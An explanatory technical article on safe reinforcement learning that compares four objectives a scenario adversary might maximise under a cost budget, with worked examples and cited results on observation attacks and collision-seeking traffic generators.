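# Choosing the objective of a scenario adversary when training reinforcement-learning policies under a cost budget

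## A policy with a cost budget and an adversary that picks its scenarios

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an agent's next action from what it observes. The policy acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and collects a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more. Safety is awkward to express through reward alone, because the designer of a driving policy, for example, would have to decide in advance how much progress along the route makes up for one collision. In safe reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a separate cost, such as one unit for every step spent in a hazardous area. The policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost per episode (one run from start to finish) within a budget.

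What a policy learns depends on the scenarios it meets in training. A scenario is one full setting of the simulator's free parameters: the layout, traffic, physics and start state. Designers can draw scenarios at random or leave the choice to an adversary, a process that picks or generates scenarios to maximise some score. Under a cost budget, at least four scores are plausible: the policy's expected cost, the amount by which that cost exceeds the budget, the reward the policy fails to collect, and the same kind of shortfall on a weighted combination of reward and cost. These scores can lead to quite different training outcomes. Researchers have compared some of them, but no published experiment seems to compare all four.

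### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a distribution over starting states. The constrained version adds a cost for each transition and a budget d. If R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode and C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is:

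maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated robot tasks. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget in the paper's tests is 25. In the navigation tasks, each step adds one unit of cost for every kind of violation occurring at that step.

Most algorithms replace the constraint with a price. The Lagrangian is

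L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

where the multiplier λ is the weight on cost, in units of reward. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem as a contest over this quantity, in which the policy makes L as large as possible and the multiplier makes it as small as possible. The contest reproduces the constraint. If a policy exceeds the budget, a large enough λ pushes its L down without limit, so that policy cannot win; if it stays within the budget, the most damaging choice of λ leaves just R(π).

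In practice the two sides take turns. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gradient step that improves the policy at the current λ, followed by a gradient step on λ itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. With d = 1, λ = 2 and η = 0.1, a measured cost of 4 raises λ to 2.3 and a measured cost of 0 lowers it to 1.9. This doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet the budget when the policy is a neural network. On one navigation task with a budget of 25, Tetteh and Fleming found that four of five standard algorithms finished with mean costs between 47 and 55.

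### A family of scenarios

A constrained Markov decision process describes one scenario. To cover many scenarios, *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) defines a family of these processes. A parameter called the context determines the transition probabilities, rewards, costs and starting states, while the sets of states and actions and the budget are the same in every scenario. If θ denotes the scenario, policy π has expected reward R(π, θ) and expected cost C(π, θ).

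In that definition the policy observes θ, but in some other work it does not. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) varies only the physics of a simulated robot, and the policy must act without knowing which version it is in. A policy that cannot tell two scenarios apart may be unable to do the best thing in both, which matters for any score that compares the policy with the best possible behaviour in a scenario.

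The table below is an example with invented numbers and a budget of d = 1. Each option is one way the policy can behave in the scenario, written as (expected reward, expected cost). The policy can tell the scenarios apart.

| Scenario | Options (reward, cost) | Policy now | Can any option meet the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | (10, 0) and (9, 0) | (9, 0) | Yes |
| Tempting shortcut | (6, 1) and (12, 5) | (6, 1) | Yes |
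| Narrow gap | (5, 1) and (7, 4) | (7, 4) | Yes |
| Blocked exit | (2, 8) | (2, 8) | No |

On the clear road the policy is safe and slightly slow. At the shortcut it takes the safe route, although the other route offers twice the reward at five times the cost. In the narrow gap it squeezes through at cost 4, although a more patient option would have cost 1. No policy can meet the budget at the blocked exit, so that scenario is infeasible; the other three are feasible. Choosing between options at random does not help, because at the shortcut and in the gap the lower-cost option already uses the whole budget, and any mixture that includes the higher-cost one exceeds it.

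### Three readings of the budget

Once there are many scenarios, "the expected cost must not exceed 1" becomes ambiguous.

The budget may apply to the average cost over deployment, so that the average of C(π, θ) must be at most d when θ is drawn from the distribution of scenarios the policy will face in use. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues first state their problem this way, as do As and colleagues. Suppose that 85 per cent of deployments are clear roads and each of the other three scenarios makes up 5 per cent. The policy in the table then has an average cost of 0.05 × (1 + 4 + 8) = 0.65. This is within the budget, even though the policy's cost in every narrow gap is four times the budget, because the clear roads add no cost and bring down the average.

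As and colleagues show how this can go wrong on hardware. They trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot with a budget on the average cost across randomised physics. The policies stayed within the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real machines. The researchers blame both the simulator's limits and the averaging, which can understate the cost under the real machine's physics. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

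A stricter reading requires C(π, θ) ≤ d in every scenario, so only the scenario with the highest C(π, θ) matters. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) uses a constraint of this form, where the scenarios are all the transition models close to a nominal one. This reading is feasible only if some policy can satisfy it. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, assume that a single policy meets the constraint in every task with a margin; in driving, they suggest, this would be a policy that avoids all collisions in all tasks. The assumption fails in the four-scenario example because no policy can meet the constraint in the blocked-exit scenario.

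Both of these readings limit an expected cost, but runs of the same policy in the same scenario can differ, so requiring every episode to stay within the budget is stricter. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has cost 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and cost 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well inside a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has four times the budgeted cost. In their measurements, the CPO algorithm finished one navigation task with a mean cost of 19, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across the algorithms and navigation tasks they tested, the average cost of the worst tenth was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, although most of those policies also exceeded the budget on their overall mean. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) sets an intermediate requirement by limiting the probability that an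 episode's total cost passes a threshold, which tolerates a few bad episodes but not many.

All four adversary scores use the expected cost or reward in a single scenario, so they apply most directly to the every-scenario reading. They can miss a tail of bad episodes in a scenario whose mean is acceptable. This cannot happen if the simulator's parameters also fix every random draw and the policy is deterministic, because each scenario then has exactly one possible episode and the two stricter readings are equivalent.

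### Why use an adversary at all

Drawing scenarios uniformly at random, which practitioners call domain randomisation, is simple and remains the default. Its main weakness is that it seldom produces rare but important scenarios. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) points out that traffic accidents are so infrequent that ordinary driving data rarely contains the situations that matter for safety. A budget on average cost makes the problem worse. If the narrow gap comes up once in a thousand episodes, the policy's cost of 4 there adds only 0.004 to the average, and the multiplier barely changes.

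Random draws also rarely produce structured scenarios. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) uses a navigation task whose free parameters are the positions of obstacles. Randomly placed blocks seldom line up into walls, so a policy trained on them is poorly prepared for a maze.

Adaptive scenario selection can also save training time, because a random sampler keeps returning to scenarios that the policy has already mastered. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) compared uniform sampling with adaptive selection on recorded traffic scenarios. Adaptive selection reached a 99 per cent success rate a billion simulation steps earlier and cut the wall-clock time by 77 per cent. The scores used for selection included estimates of regret and a measure of how inconsistently the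 policy succeeds, and the task had no separate cost budget. The result therefore supports choosing scenarios according to the policy's current weaknesses, but it does not favour any one of the four scores here.

An adversary tends to fail by generating scenarios that no policy could solve. When Dennis and colleagues trained one to minimise the policy's reward, it built mazes with unreachable goals, so they proposed the PAIRED algorithm, which is based on regret instead. Mei and colleagues describe the same problem in traffic, where generators that maximise collisions drift towards crashes that no driver could avoid.

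### The training loop

Dennis and colleagues coined the term "unsupervised environment design" for automatically generating training scenarios that adapt to the current policy. Researchers in this area call a scenario a level. With a cost budget added, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The adversary picks a scenario θ, either by generating one or by selecting from a stored collection.
2. The policy runs one or more episodes in θ, and the averages of total reward and total cost give estimates of R(π, θ) and C(π, θ).
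3. The learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the Lagrangian at the current λ.
4. The multiplier rises if the measured cost was above d and falls if it was below.
5. The adversary receives its score for θ and shifts towards scenarios that score highly.

The cost in step 4 comes from the adversary's scenarios, which need not resemble deployment. The policy also changes in every round, so a scenario's old score may no longer apply. In their driving experiments, Koprulu and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to stored scenarios that the policy had not seen recently.

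Step 5 does not specify the score. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines adversarial scenario generation as a search for the θ that maximises a loss, and notes that the exact loss depends on the method. When reward already includes the penalty for accidents, as in the driving work of Mei and colleagues, the obvious choice is to minimise reward. With a separate cost, that choice is no longer obvious. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies an adversary that interferes at every step of an episode, and notes that the interference that lowers reward most need not be the interference that worsens the constraint violation most. A single adversary optimising a weighted sum of the two may then find neither. The same can happen when the adversary only picks scenarios. Among the three feasible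 scenarios in the table, the policy's reward is lowest at the shortcut (6) and its cost is highest in the gap (4).

### The four scores

For the current policy π and a candidate scenario θ, the scores are:

- **Expected cost:** C(π, θ)
- **Violation of the budget**, or excess cost: max(0, C(π, θ) − d)
- **Reward regret:** max over π′ of R(π′, θ), minus R(π, θ)
- **Lagrangian regret:** max over π′ of L(π′, θ, λ), minus L(π, θ, λ), where L(π, θ, λ) = R(π, θ) − λ (C(π, θ) − d)

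Excess cost is already a common measure. Koprulu and colleagues sum it over training to quantify how unsafe the learning process was, though their method, safe curriculum generation, starts with low-cost scenarios, the opposite of an adversary's approach. In the two regrets, π′ is the policy against which the current policy's shortfall is measured. It ranges over all policies, including those that break the budget. Lagrangian regret uses the same λ for both policies.

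Lagrangian regret takes one more step to calculate than the other scores. With λ = 2, the policy's present behaviour in the narrow gap has a Lagrangian value of 7 − 2 × (4 − 1) = 1. The patient option has a value of 5 − 2 × (1 − 1) = 5, so the regret is 5 − 1 = 4. The results for every scenario and score are below, with the adversary's pick in bold.

| Scenario | Expected cost | Violation | Reward regret | Lagrangian regret (λ = 2) |
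|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tempting shortcut | 1 | 0 | **6** | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 4 | 3 | 0 | **4** |
| Blocked exit | **8** | **7** | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that maximises expected cost or violation picks the blocked exit. One that maximises reward regret picks the tempting shortcut, where the policy is already within its budget. One that maximises Lagrangian regret at λ = 2 picks the narrow gap.

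## Adversaries that maximise expected cost

Expected cost, the score that led the adversary to choose the blocked exit in the four-scenario example, takes less information to compute than any of the other scores. The trainer runs the current policy for a few episodes in each candidate scenario, averages the total costs and keeps the candidate with the highest average. The trainer does not need to train a second policy for comparison, know how well the best policy would do in the scenario, or use the budget to rank the candidates.

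When episodes are slow to run, a cost critic can replace some of them. A critic is a neural network that predicts total future cost from the current state and action, and safe reinforcement-learning algorithms usually train one already. Estimates from episodes and from critics are both noisy, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If the adversary compares 500 scenarios on two episodes each, the top scenario may rank first only because both of its runs were unlucky. Running new episodes in the chosen scenario gives a less biased estimate of its cost.

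### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose that the adversary has found θ*, the true maximiser of C(π, θ) for a policy π, and that the policy's expected cost there is within the budget. Then, for every scenario θ that the adversary could have picked,

C(π, θ) ≤ C(π, θ*) ≤ d

so the policy meets the budget in all of them, as the every-scenario reading requires.

The argument is valid, but its premises are hard to satisfy. Few searches over layouts and traffic find the exact maximum. If the search can miss it by up to 10 units of cost, a policy that passes the test with a budget of 25 is only guaranteed an expected cost of at most 35. The scenario with the highest expected cost also changes with the policy, so a trainer who wants the guarantee has to freeze the final policy and search again from scratch. Even then, the guarantee covers only expected cost, so single episodes can exceed the budget.

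Finding such a policy is a separate difficulty. In an ordinary constrained problem, under mild conditions, the game between policy and multiplier has the same value whichever moves first. This property, called strong duality, justifies tuning a multiplier. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, showed that strong duality can fail when reward and constraint are each evaluated in their worst case over a set of environments. Their counterexample has only two states, two actions and one uncertain transition probability. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch described earlier between the worst cases for reward and for cost. When strong duality fails, a multiplier method may miss the best policy that meets the budget, although Ma and colleagues note that their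 result does not rule out success. Their own algorithm does not use a multiplier.

### Unavoidable cost

The policy's cost in a scenario is the lowest cost any policy could achieve there plus the excess that a better policy could avoid. In the narrow gap, the policy's cost of 4 consists of 1 unavoidable unit and 3 avoidable ones. In the blocked exit, all 8 units are unavoidable. An adversary that maximises expected cost ranks scenarios by the total, regardless of how much of it is avoidable.

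In the example, the policy cannot learn to bring the cost of the blocked exit below 8, so the adversary picks that scenario in every round. The policy therefore never trains in the gap, where it could reduce the cost by 3 units, and the multiplier keeps growing. The guarantee also does not apply, because a single infeasible scenario violates its premise.

Removing the infeasible scenarios helps a great deal, but ranking the rest by expected cost is still a poor guide to where training can reduce cost most. Take a budget of 25 and two feasible scenarios. In scenario A the policy's cost is 30 and the lowest achievable cost is 24. In scenario B the policy's cost is 28 and the lowest achievable cost is 2. The adversary starts with A, where training can remove at most 6 units, although it could remove up to 26 in B. This only delays training on B, because the adversary switches to B once the policy's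 cost in A drops below 28. In contrast, the adversary can keep selecting an infeasible scenario for the whole of training if that scenario's lowest achievable cost is high enough.

### Attacks on what the policy observes

The best-known experiments on cost-maximising adversaries concern a different kind of adversary, one that leaves the scenario alone and corrupts the policy's observations. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, let an attacker shift each observation by a small amount, as a faulty sensor might. The policy then chooses its action from the false observation, and the action takes effect in the true state. The researchers compared several attackers with the same limit on the size of the shift:

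- The maximum-cost attacker chooses the false observation that leads to the action with the highest predicted future cost.
- The maximum-reward attacker does the same with predicted future reward.
- The maximum-action-difference attacker, an older method from ordinary reinforcement learning, changes the policy's distribution over actions as much as it can. An adaptive version attacks only in states where the predicted cost is already high.

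A random attacker served as a baseline. The cost and reward attackers need only the policy and its critic to find the false observation. They start at the true observation, take a few gradient steps towards higher predicted cost or reward, and pull the result back inside the permitted range. This takes about 10 milliseconds.

An attacker can push a policy over its cost budget by maximising the policy's reward. Liu and colleagues explain this danger using the idea of a tempting policy, which has a higher expected reward than the best policy that meets the budget. Every tempting policy must exceed the budget, because no policy within the budget can earn more than the best one. So if an attacker raises an optimal policy's reward above its normal level, the cost must also go over the budget. But a policy that was slower than it had to be could gain some reward without any violation.

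An optimal policy also has little room for error. Liu and colleagues show that where tempting policies exist, the optimal policy uses the budget exactly, provided that policies may randomise at the start of an episode. If some budget were left over, following a tempting policy in a small, randomly chosen fraction of episodes would raise the average reward while keeping the average cost within the limit.

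The tests used simulated robots. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. The table gives average results over 50 episodes for each of five training runs. The ordinary policy was trained with a multiplier and no attacker.

| Task and policy | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, adaptive action attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack |
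|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run, ordinary | 561 | 0.16 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Car-Run, trained against maximum cost | 506 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Car-Run, trained against maximum reward | 498 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Ant-Run, ordinary | 703 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Ant-Run, trained against maximum cost | 615 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Ant-Run, trained against maximum reward | 596 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

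On Car-Run, both of the new attacks raised the cost of an almost perfectly safe policy to about 184 and its reward from 561 to 625. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual. The adaptive action attack had little effect on cost. Changing the policy's actions as much as possible tends to make the car drive badly, and often too slowly to break the speed limit.

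In Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack produced nearly twice as much cost as the maximum-cost attack. No attack can, by definition, produce more cost than the true cost maximiser, so the practical maximum-cost attack must have fallen far short of the real maximum. One likely reason is that its critic predicts the policy's future cost without further attacks, so the attacker chooses each false observation as if it were the last. Cost is also often zero until something goes wrong, which leaves the gradient little to follow, while reward varies at every step. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a reinforcement-learning agent as the attacker, which lets it plan perturbations over many steps.

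This shortfall weakens the guarantee. Liu and colleagues state a version of it for observations, in which a policy that meets the budget under the maximum-cost attacker meets it under every perturbation of the permitted size. That holds for the exact attacker, but the attacker in the Ant-Run experiment was not exact, so a policy with an acceptable cost against it could have had a much higher cost against another attack. The guarantee for the maximum-reward attacker is weaker even in theory. A policy that meets the budget under that attacker cannot be pushed into tempting behaviour, but it may still exceed the budget in some less rewarding way.

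Temptation does not explain all the results either. The paper also includes Circle tasks, in which a robot earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the safe region. On Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack raised the cost from 1.3 to 89 but lowered the reward from 447 to 296, so the policy broke the constraint without earning more. On Drone-Circle, the adaptive action attack caused slightly more cost (29) than either of the new attacks (24 and 20).

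### The price of training against the attacks

Liu and colleagues then trained policies on episodes perturbed by one of the new attackers. They widened the range of the perturbations gradually, because a strong attacker at the start can keep the policy from exploring. On Car-Run, costs under attack fell from 184 to almost zero, and on Ant-Run they fell to between 1 and 5.3. Training against the maximum-reward attacker gave the safer policy on Ant-Run even under the maximum-cost attack, which again suggests that the cost attacker was less useful for training there.

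This protection reduced the policies' reward on unattacked episodes. The loss was about 10 per cent on Car-Run and 12 to 15 per cent on Ant-Run, but on the Circle tasks it was around 40 per cent for the car and 49 to 56 per cent for the drone. Some loss is reasonable, because a policy with unreliable sensors should keep further from the boundary, but half the reward is a lot to lose for protection against errors that may never occur.

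The success of training against these attackers is weak evidence for training against a maximum-cost scenario adversary, which can make cost unavoidable by blocking an exit. The attacks change neither the environment nor its true states, so the lowest achievable cost on Car-Run is the same with and without an attacker. The ordinary policy shows that this cost is at most 0.16, so a policy with accurate observations could have avoided practically all of the 184 units. Limiting the size of the perturbation also limits the damage. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the attacked cost that shrinks towards the budget as the permitted shift goes to zero. Limiting the size of a change to the scenario gives no comparable protection, since moving one obstacle a short distance can close the only safe route.

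The result for reward maximisation transfers even less well. An attacker that alters observations cannot change the policy's options, so it steers the policy towards a more rewarding one, which may be forbidden. An adversary that picks scenarios does change the options, and a scenario with a high reward may just be easy. In the four example scenarios, the policy earns its highest reward on the clear road, where its cost is zero.

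### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training against one attacker can leave a policy exposed to others. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, try to avoid this by estimating the worst-case cost directly. Their method first bounds the set of actions that the policy could take at a state if its observation were off by any permitted amount. It then trains a critic on the assumption that the most costly action in that set is the one that happens, at this step and at every later one. In symbols, the worst-case cost of action a in state s is

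Q(s, a) = expected value of [ c(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where c is the immediate cost, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ that a false observation could provoke in s′. (The training loss printed in the paper has a minimum in place of this maximum, presumably a slip.) The policy must keep this worst-case estimate, rather than its ordinary expected cost, within the budget. Because the critic looks ahead to further interference, it does not share the short-sightedness of the earlier maximum-cost attacker. TCRL also adds two constraints on the pattern of rewards over time, meant to make the policy harder for an attacker to predict.

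The researchers tested the method against a new attacker whose perturbations can grow during an episode. The table shows costs under that attacker and under the maximum-cost attacker from 2022, averaged over 50 episodes and ten random seeds.

| Task | New attack: ordinary policy | New attack: trained against maximum cost | New attack: TCRL | Maximum-cost attack: trained against maximum cost | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL |
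|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the new attack on every task, but the policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker did better than TCRL against that attacker on every task. The new attacker uses TCRL's own worst-case critic to choose its perturbations. It may also have been poorly suited to attacking the TCRL policies. It is meant to lower the reward as well as raise the cost, but on Car-Run it raised their reward from 760 to 900. The critic does seem to matter. When Xu and colleagues removed the worst-case cost constraint, the cost under the new attack rose from 1.6 to 27.6 on Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 20.5 on Car-Run.

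A scenario adversary could use the same idea and learn a critic that estimates the worst cost over many layouts or physics settings, so it would not have to search for the worst one in every round. Unavoidable cost would still be a problem, because the blocked exit would determine even a perfect estimate of the worst case.

### Traffic generators that look for collisions

Driving researchers have the most experience with adversaries that change the scenario itself. If a collision costs one unit, ends the episode and is the only source of cost, the policy's expected cost is its probability of colliding, so a generator that maximises collisions also maximises expected cost. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common set-up, in which the generator is the learning agent and controls one or more surrounding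 vehicles, while the driving policy under test is part of the generator's environment.

Other generators optimise trajectories directly. STRIVE uses gradients to search a learned model of normal traffic, KING adds the physics of vehicle motion, and CAT takes likely paths for a nearby vehicle from a motion-prediction model and selects one that is likely to hit the policy's car. A more recent example, *CCFM* (2026), picks the most threatening type of collision that is physically possible, assigns one vehicle to cause it, and lets the others react normally.

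Generators optimised only for collisions tend to produce unrealistic traffic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes vehicles that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to reach their target. Designers add realism constraints to prevent this, though *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that strict constraints can make the adversary less effective. A realistic scenario may still be infeasible, meaning that the policy has no way to avoid a collision. For example, a car that rams the policy's vehicle from a blind spot may be moving plausibly. FREA and some later generators therefore restrict the search to scenarios that the policy can still escape.

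Mei and colleagues explain that when a crash is inescapable, the return is a large negative number whatever the policy does, so the episode contains almost no information about which action was better, and the policy drifts towards excessive caution. To measure how often such cases arise, they had a rule-based expert that knew the other vehicles' future paths drive through the output of an existing generator. The expert crashed or failed to complete enough of the route in 606 cases, about 4 per cent. The percentage fits a count over every path that the generator proposed, 32 for each of 480 recorded scenes. A system that then keeps only the path most likely to cause a collision would probably select these cases more than 4 per cent of the time.

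The most direct evidence on training comes from *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026). Its generator, COSTER, works backwards from a collision. It chooses a moment in a recorded scene when the speeds of surrounding traffic are hardest to predict, places a new vehicle in contact with the target car in a position that fits the traffic, and then generates a path that could have brought the vehicle there. An earlier method, Adv-BMT, also works backwards but places the vehicle at random and always uses the same collision time. CAT and a fourth method, SEAL, alter the path of a vehicle already in the scene.

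Kim and Choi trained driving policies on 1,000 scenarios from each generator and, as a control, on 1,000 unmodified recordings. They then tested the policies on ordinary recorded traffic and on a hard set drawn from the riskiest fifth of recordings.

| Training scenarios | Generated scenarios with a collision | Adversary leaves the road | Policy's collision rate, ordinary set | Policy's collision rate, hard set |
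|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified recordings | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| CAT | 53% | 12% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| SEAL | 61% | 19% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Adv-BMT | 100% | 62% | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| COSTER | 100% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The number of collisions an adversary causes does not determine how useful its scenarios are for training. Adv-BMT and COSTER cause similar numbers of collisions, but training on Adv-BMT's scenarios made the policy worse than training with no adversary, while training on COSTER's cut the collision rate on the hard set by nearly a third. Part of that gain comes from using five paths for each collision; with a single path, the collision rate was 0.24. CAT's scenarios made no clear difference.

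The second column counts collisions with the target car's original path. A policy that takes over the car can brake or swerve, so a figure of 100 per cent does not mean that the crashes were unavoidable, and Kim and Choi did not measure how many were. COSTER's scenarios differ from Adv-BMT's in at least two other ways. Their vehicles stay on the road far more often, and the points of impact are much more varied. Kim and Choi built hybrids of the two generators and found that the placement of the vehicle accounts for most of the difference in off-road driving. They did not train policies on the hybrids, so it is unclear whether realism, variety or avoidability made COSTER's scenarios better for training.

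## Adversaries that maximise violation of the budget

An adversary that maximises violation of the budget selects the scenario in which the policy exceeds its budget by the most. When all scenarios share one budget, this is usually the same scenario that an adversary maximising expected cost would select, although that adversary ignores the budget. The two can select different scenarios when budgets differ between scenarios, when there are several constraints, or when the trainer measures violation episode by episode.

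### Three ways to score a violation

Let Z be the total cost of a single episode of policy π in scenario θ, so that C(π, θ) is the mean of Z. At least three scores could reasonably go by the name of violation:

- the excess of the mean cost, max(0, C(π, θ) − d)
- the mean per-episode excess, which is the mean of max(0, Z − d)
- the probability of violation, which is the probability that Z > d

In this example, the budget is d = 2. In scenario A, the policy's cost is 3 in every episode. In scenario B, it is 40 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest.

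| Scenario | Mean cost | Excess of the mean | Mean per-episode excess | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 40 in one episode of ten | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |

An adversary that maximises the probability of violation picks A, while one that maximises either of the other two scores picks B. Those two scores can also lead to different choices. If the bad episodes in B cost 20 instead of 40, the mean cost in B is exactly 2 and the excess of the mean is 0, so an adversary that maximises the excess of the mean now picks A. The mean per-episode excess is still higher in B, at 1.8 against 1 in A.

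The usual budget limits mean cost, so the matching violation score is the amount by which the mean exceeds the budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out a weakness of this score, which is that it gives policies with the same mean cost the same violation, however differently their costs are spread over episodes. The alternative is to measure each episode's excess over the budget and average those. This score is always at least as large, because episodes under budget don't offset episodes over budget. A trainer who adopts it therefore enforces a stricter requirement than the original budget.

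The probability of violation matches the limit described earlier on how often an episode's cost may exceed a threshold. This score ignores the size of a violation. If training lowers the cost in scenario A from 3 to 2.1, which is still above the threshold, the probability stays at 1.

A limit on the mean cost sometimes implies a limit on the probability that an episode is unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a cost for which this holds, and without discounting that cost is the number of unsafe steps. If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.05, then at most 5 per cent of episodes can contain one. A low probability does not imply a low mean, since a policy with 100 unsafe steps in 1 per cent of its episodes averages one unsafe step per episode. A mean budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode puts almost no limit on how often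 a policy is unsafe.

All three scores are hard to estimate when bad episodes are rare. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing an expected cost exactly would require infinitely many episodes. In scenario B, there is a 59 per cent chance that the bad outcome doesn't occur in five test episodes, in which case every score is estimated at zero. It takes 22 episodes to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A trainer who runs one episode per scenario and computes max(0, Z − d) is estimating the mean per-episode excess, which is 3.8 in B, rather than the excess of the mean, which is 2.

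### When violation and expected cost pick the same scenario

Suppose all scenarios share the budget d and the policy's expected cost exceeds d in at least one of them. The excess of the mean is zero when expected cost is at or below d, and rises one for one with expected cost above d. The scenario with the highest expected cost therefore also has the highest excess. Everything in the previous section about the maximum-cost adversary also applies here, including its tendency to choose the blocked exit. Only subtracting the lowest achievable cost, instead of the budget, would remove that tendency.

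Expected cost and violation still produce different training distributions if the adversary samples scenarios in proportion to their scores. With a budget of 25 and three scenarios that cost 20, 26 and 30, sampling by expected cost gives them 26, 34 and 39 per cent of the episodes. Sampling by violation gives them 0, 17 and 83 per cent. This concentrates training on the scenarios that break the constraint, but the policy gets no practice in those where it is only just safe, and its cost there may gradually rise again.

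When budgets differ between scenarios, an adversary that maximises violation can choose a different scenario from one that maximises expected cost. A designer might allow 10 units of cost in a crowded car park and 1 on an empty road. If the policy's expected costs are 11 in the car park and 5 on the road, the car park has the higher cost, but the road has the larger violation, 4 against 1.

With several constraints, the adversary needs a rule for combining them. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, take the worst case of each cost over a set of environments, subtract that cost's threshold, and keep the largest difference. (They have since withdrawn the paper's main optimality result because of an error in a proof, but this does not affect the definition.) Which difference is largest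 depends on the units. Suppose the budgets are 1 collision and 20 seconds of speeding. In one scenario the policy averages no collisions and 24 seconds of speeding, and in another it averages 3 collisions and 5 seconds. In raw units the violations are 4 and 2, so the adversary would choose the first scenario. As shares of the budget they are 20 per cent and 200 per cent, so it would choose the second, which seems closer to what most designers would want.

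The third difference appears when the policy is within its budget in every scenario that the adversary tries. Violation is then zero everywhere, so the adversary has nothing to maximise. If the search covered every scenario, the policy meets the every-scenario requirement. If the search missed a dangerous scenario, the adversary no longer has the best information for finding it, which is how close each scenario's cost is to the budget. A scenario with cost 24 against a budget of 25 may be one small change away from a violation, but it scores zero, the same as an empty road. Scoring C(π, θ) − d without clipping at zero restores this information, and with a common budget it ranks scenarios exactly as expected cost does.

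### Cancellation and clipping

Clipping therefore adds little when the adversary chooses a single scenario, and it may do harm. It becomes important when violations are added or averaged, because without it negative values cancel positive ones.

The four-scenario example from the start has a budget of 1, with 85 per cent clear roads and 5 per cent each of the other scenarios. The unclipped violations are −1 on the clear road, 0 at the shortcut, 3 in the gap and 7 at the blocked exit. Their weighted average is −0.35, so an adversary that scored whole mixtures of scenarios this way would rate this one as safe. Clipping each violation at zero before averaging gives 0.5.

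Violations can also cancel out over time. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) give the example of a learner that alternates between exceeding its budget by ε and staying ε below it. After T rounds the unclipped sum is at most ε, but the clipped sum is εT/2 because the learner exceeded the budget in half of the rounds. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object to this cancellation on practical grounds, because driving too cautiously in one episode does not undo a crash in the previous one.

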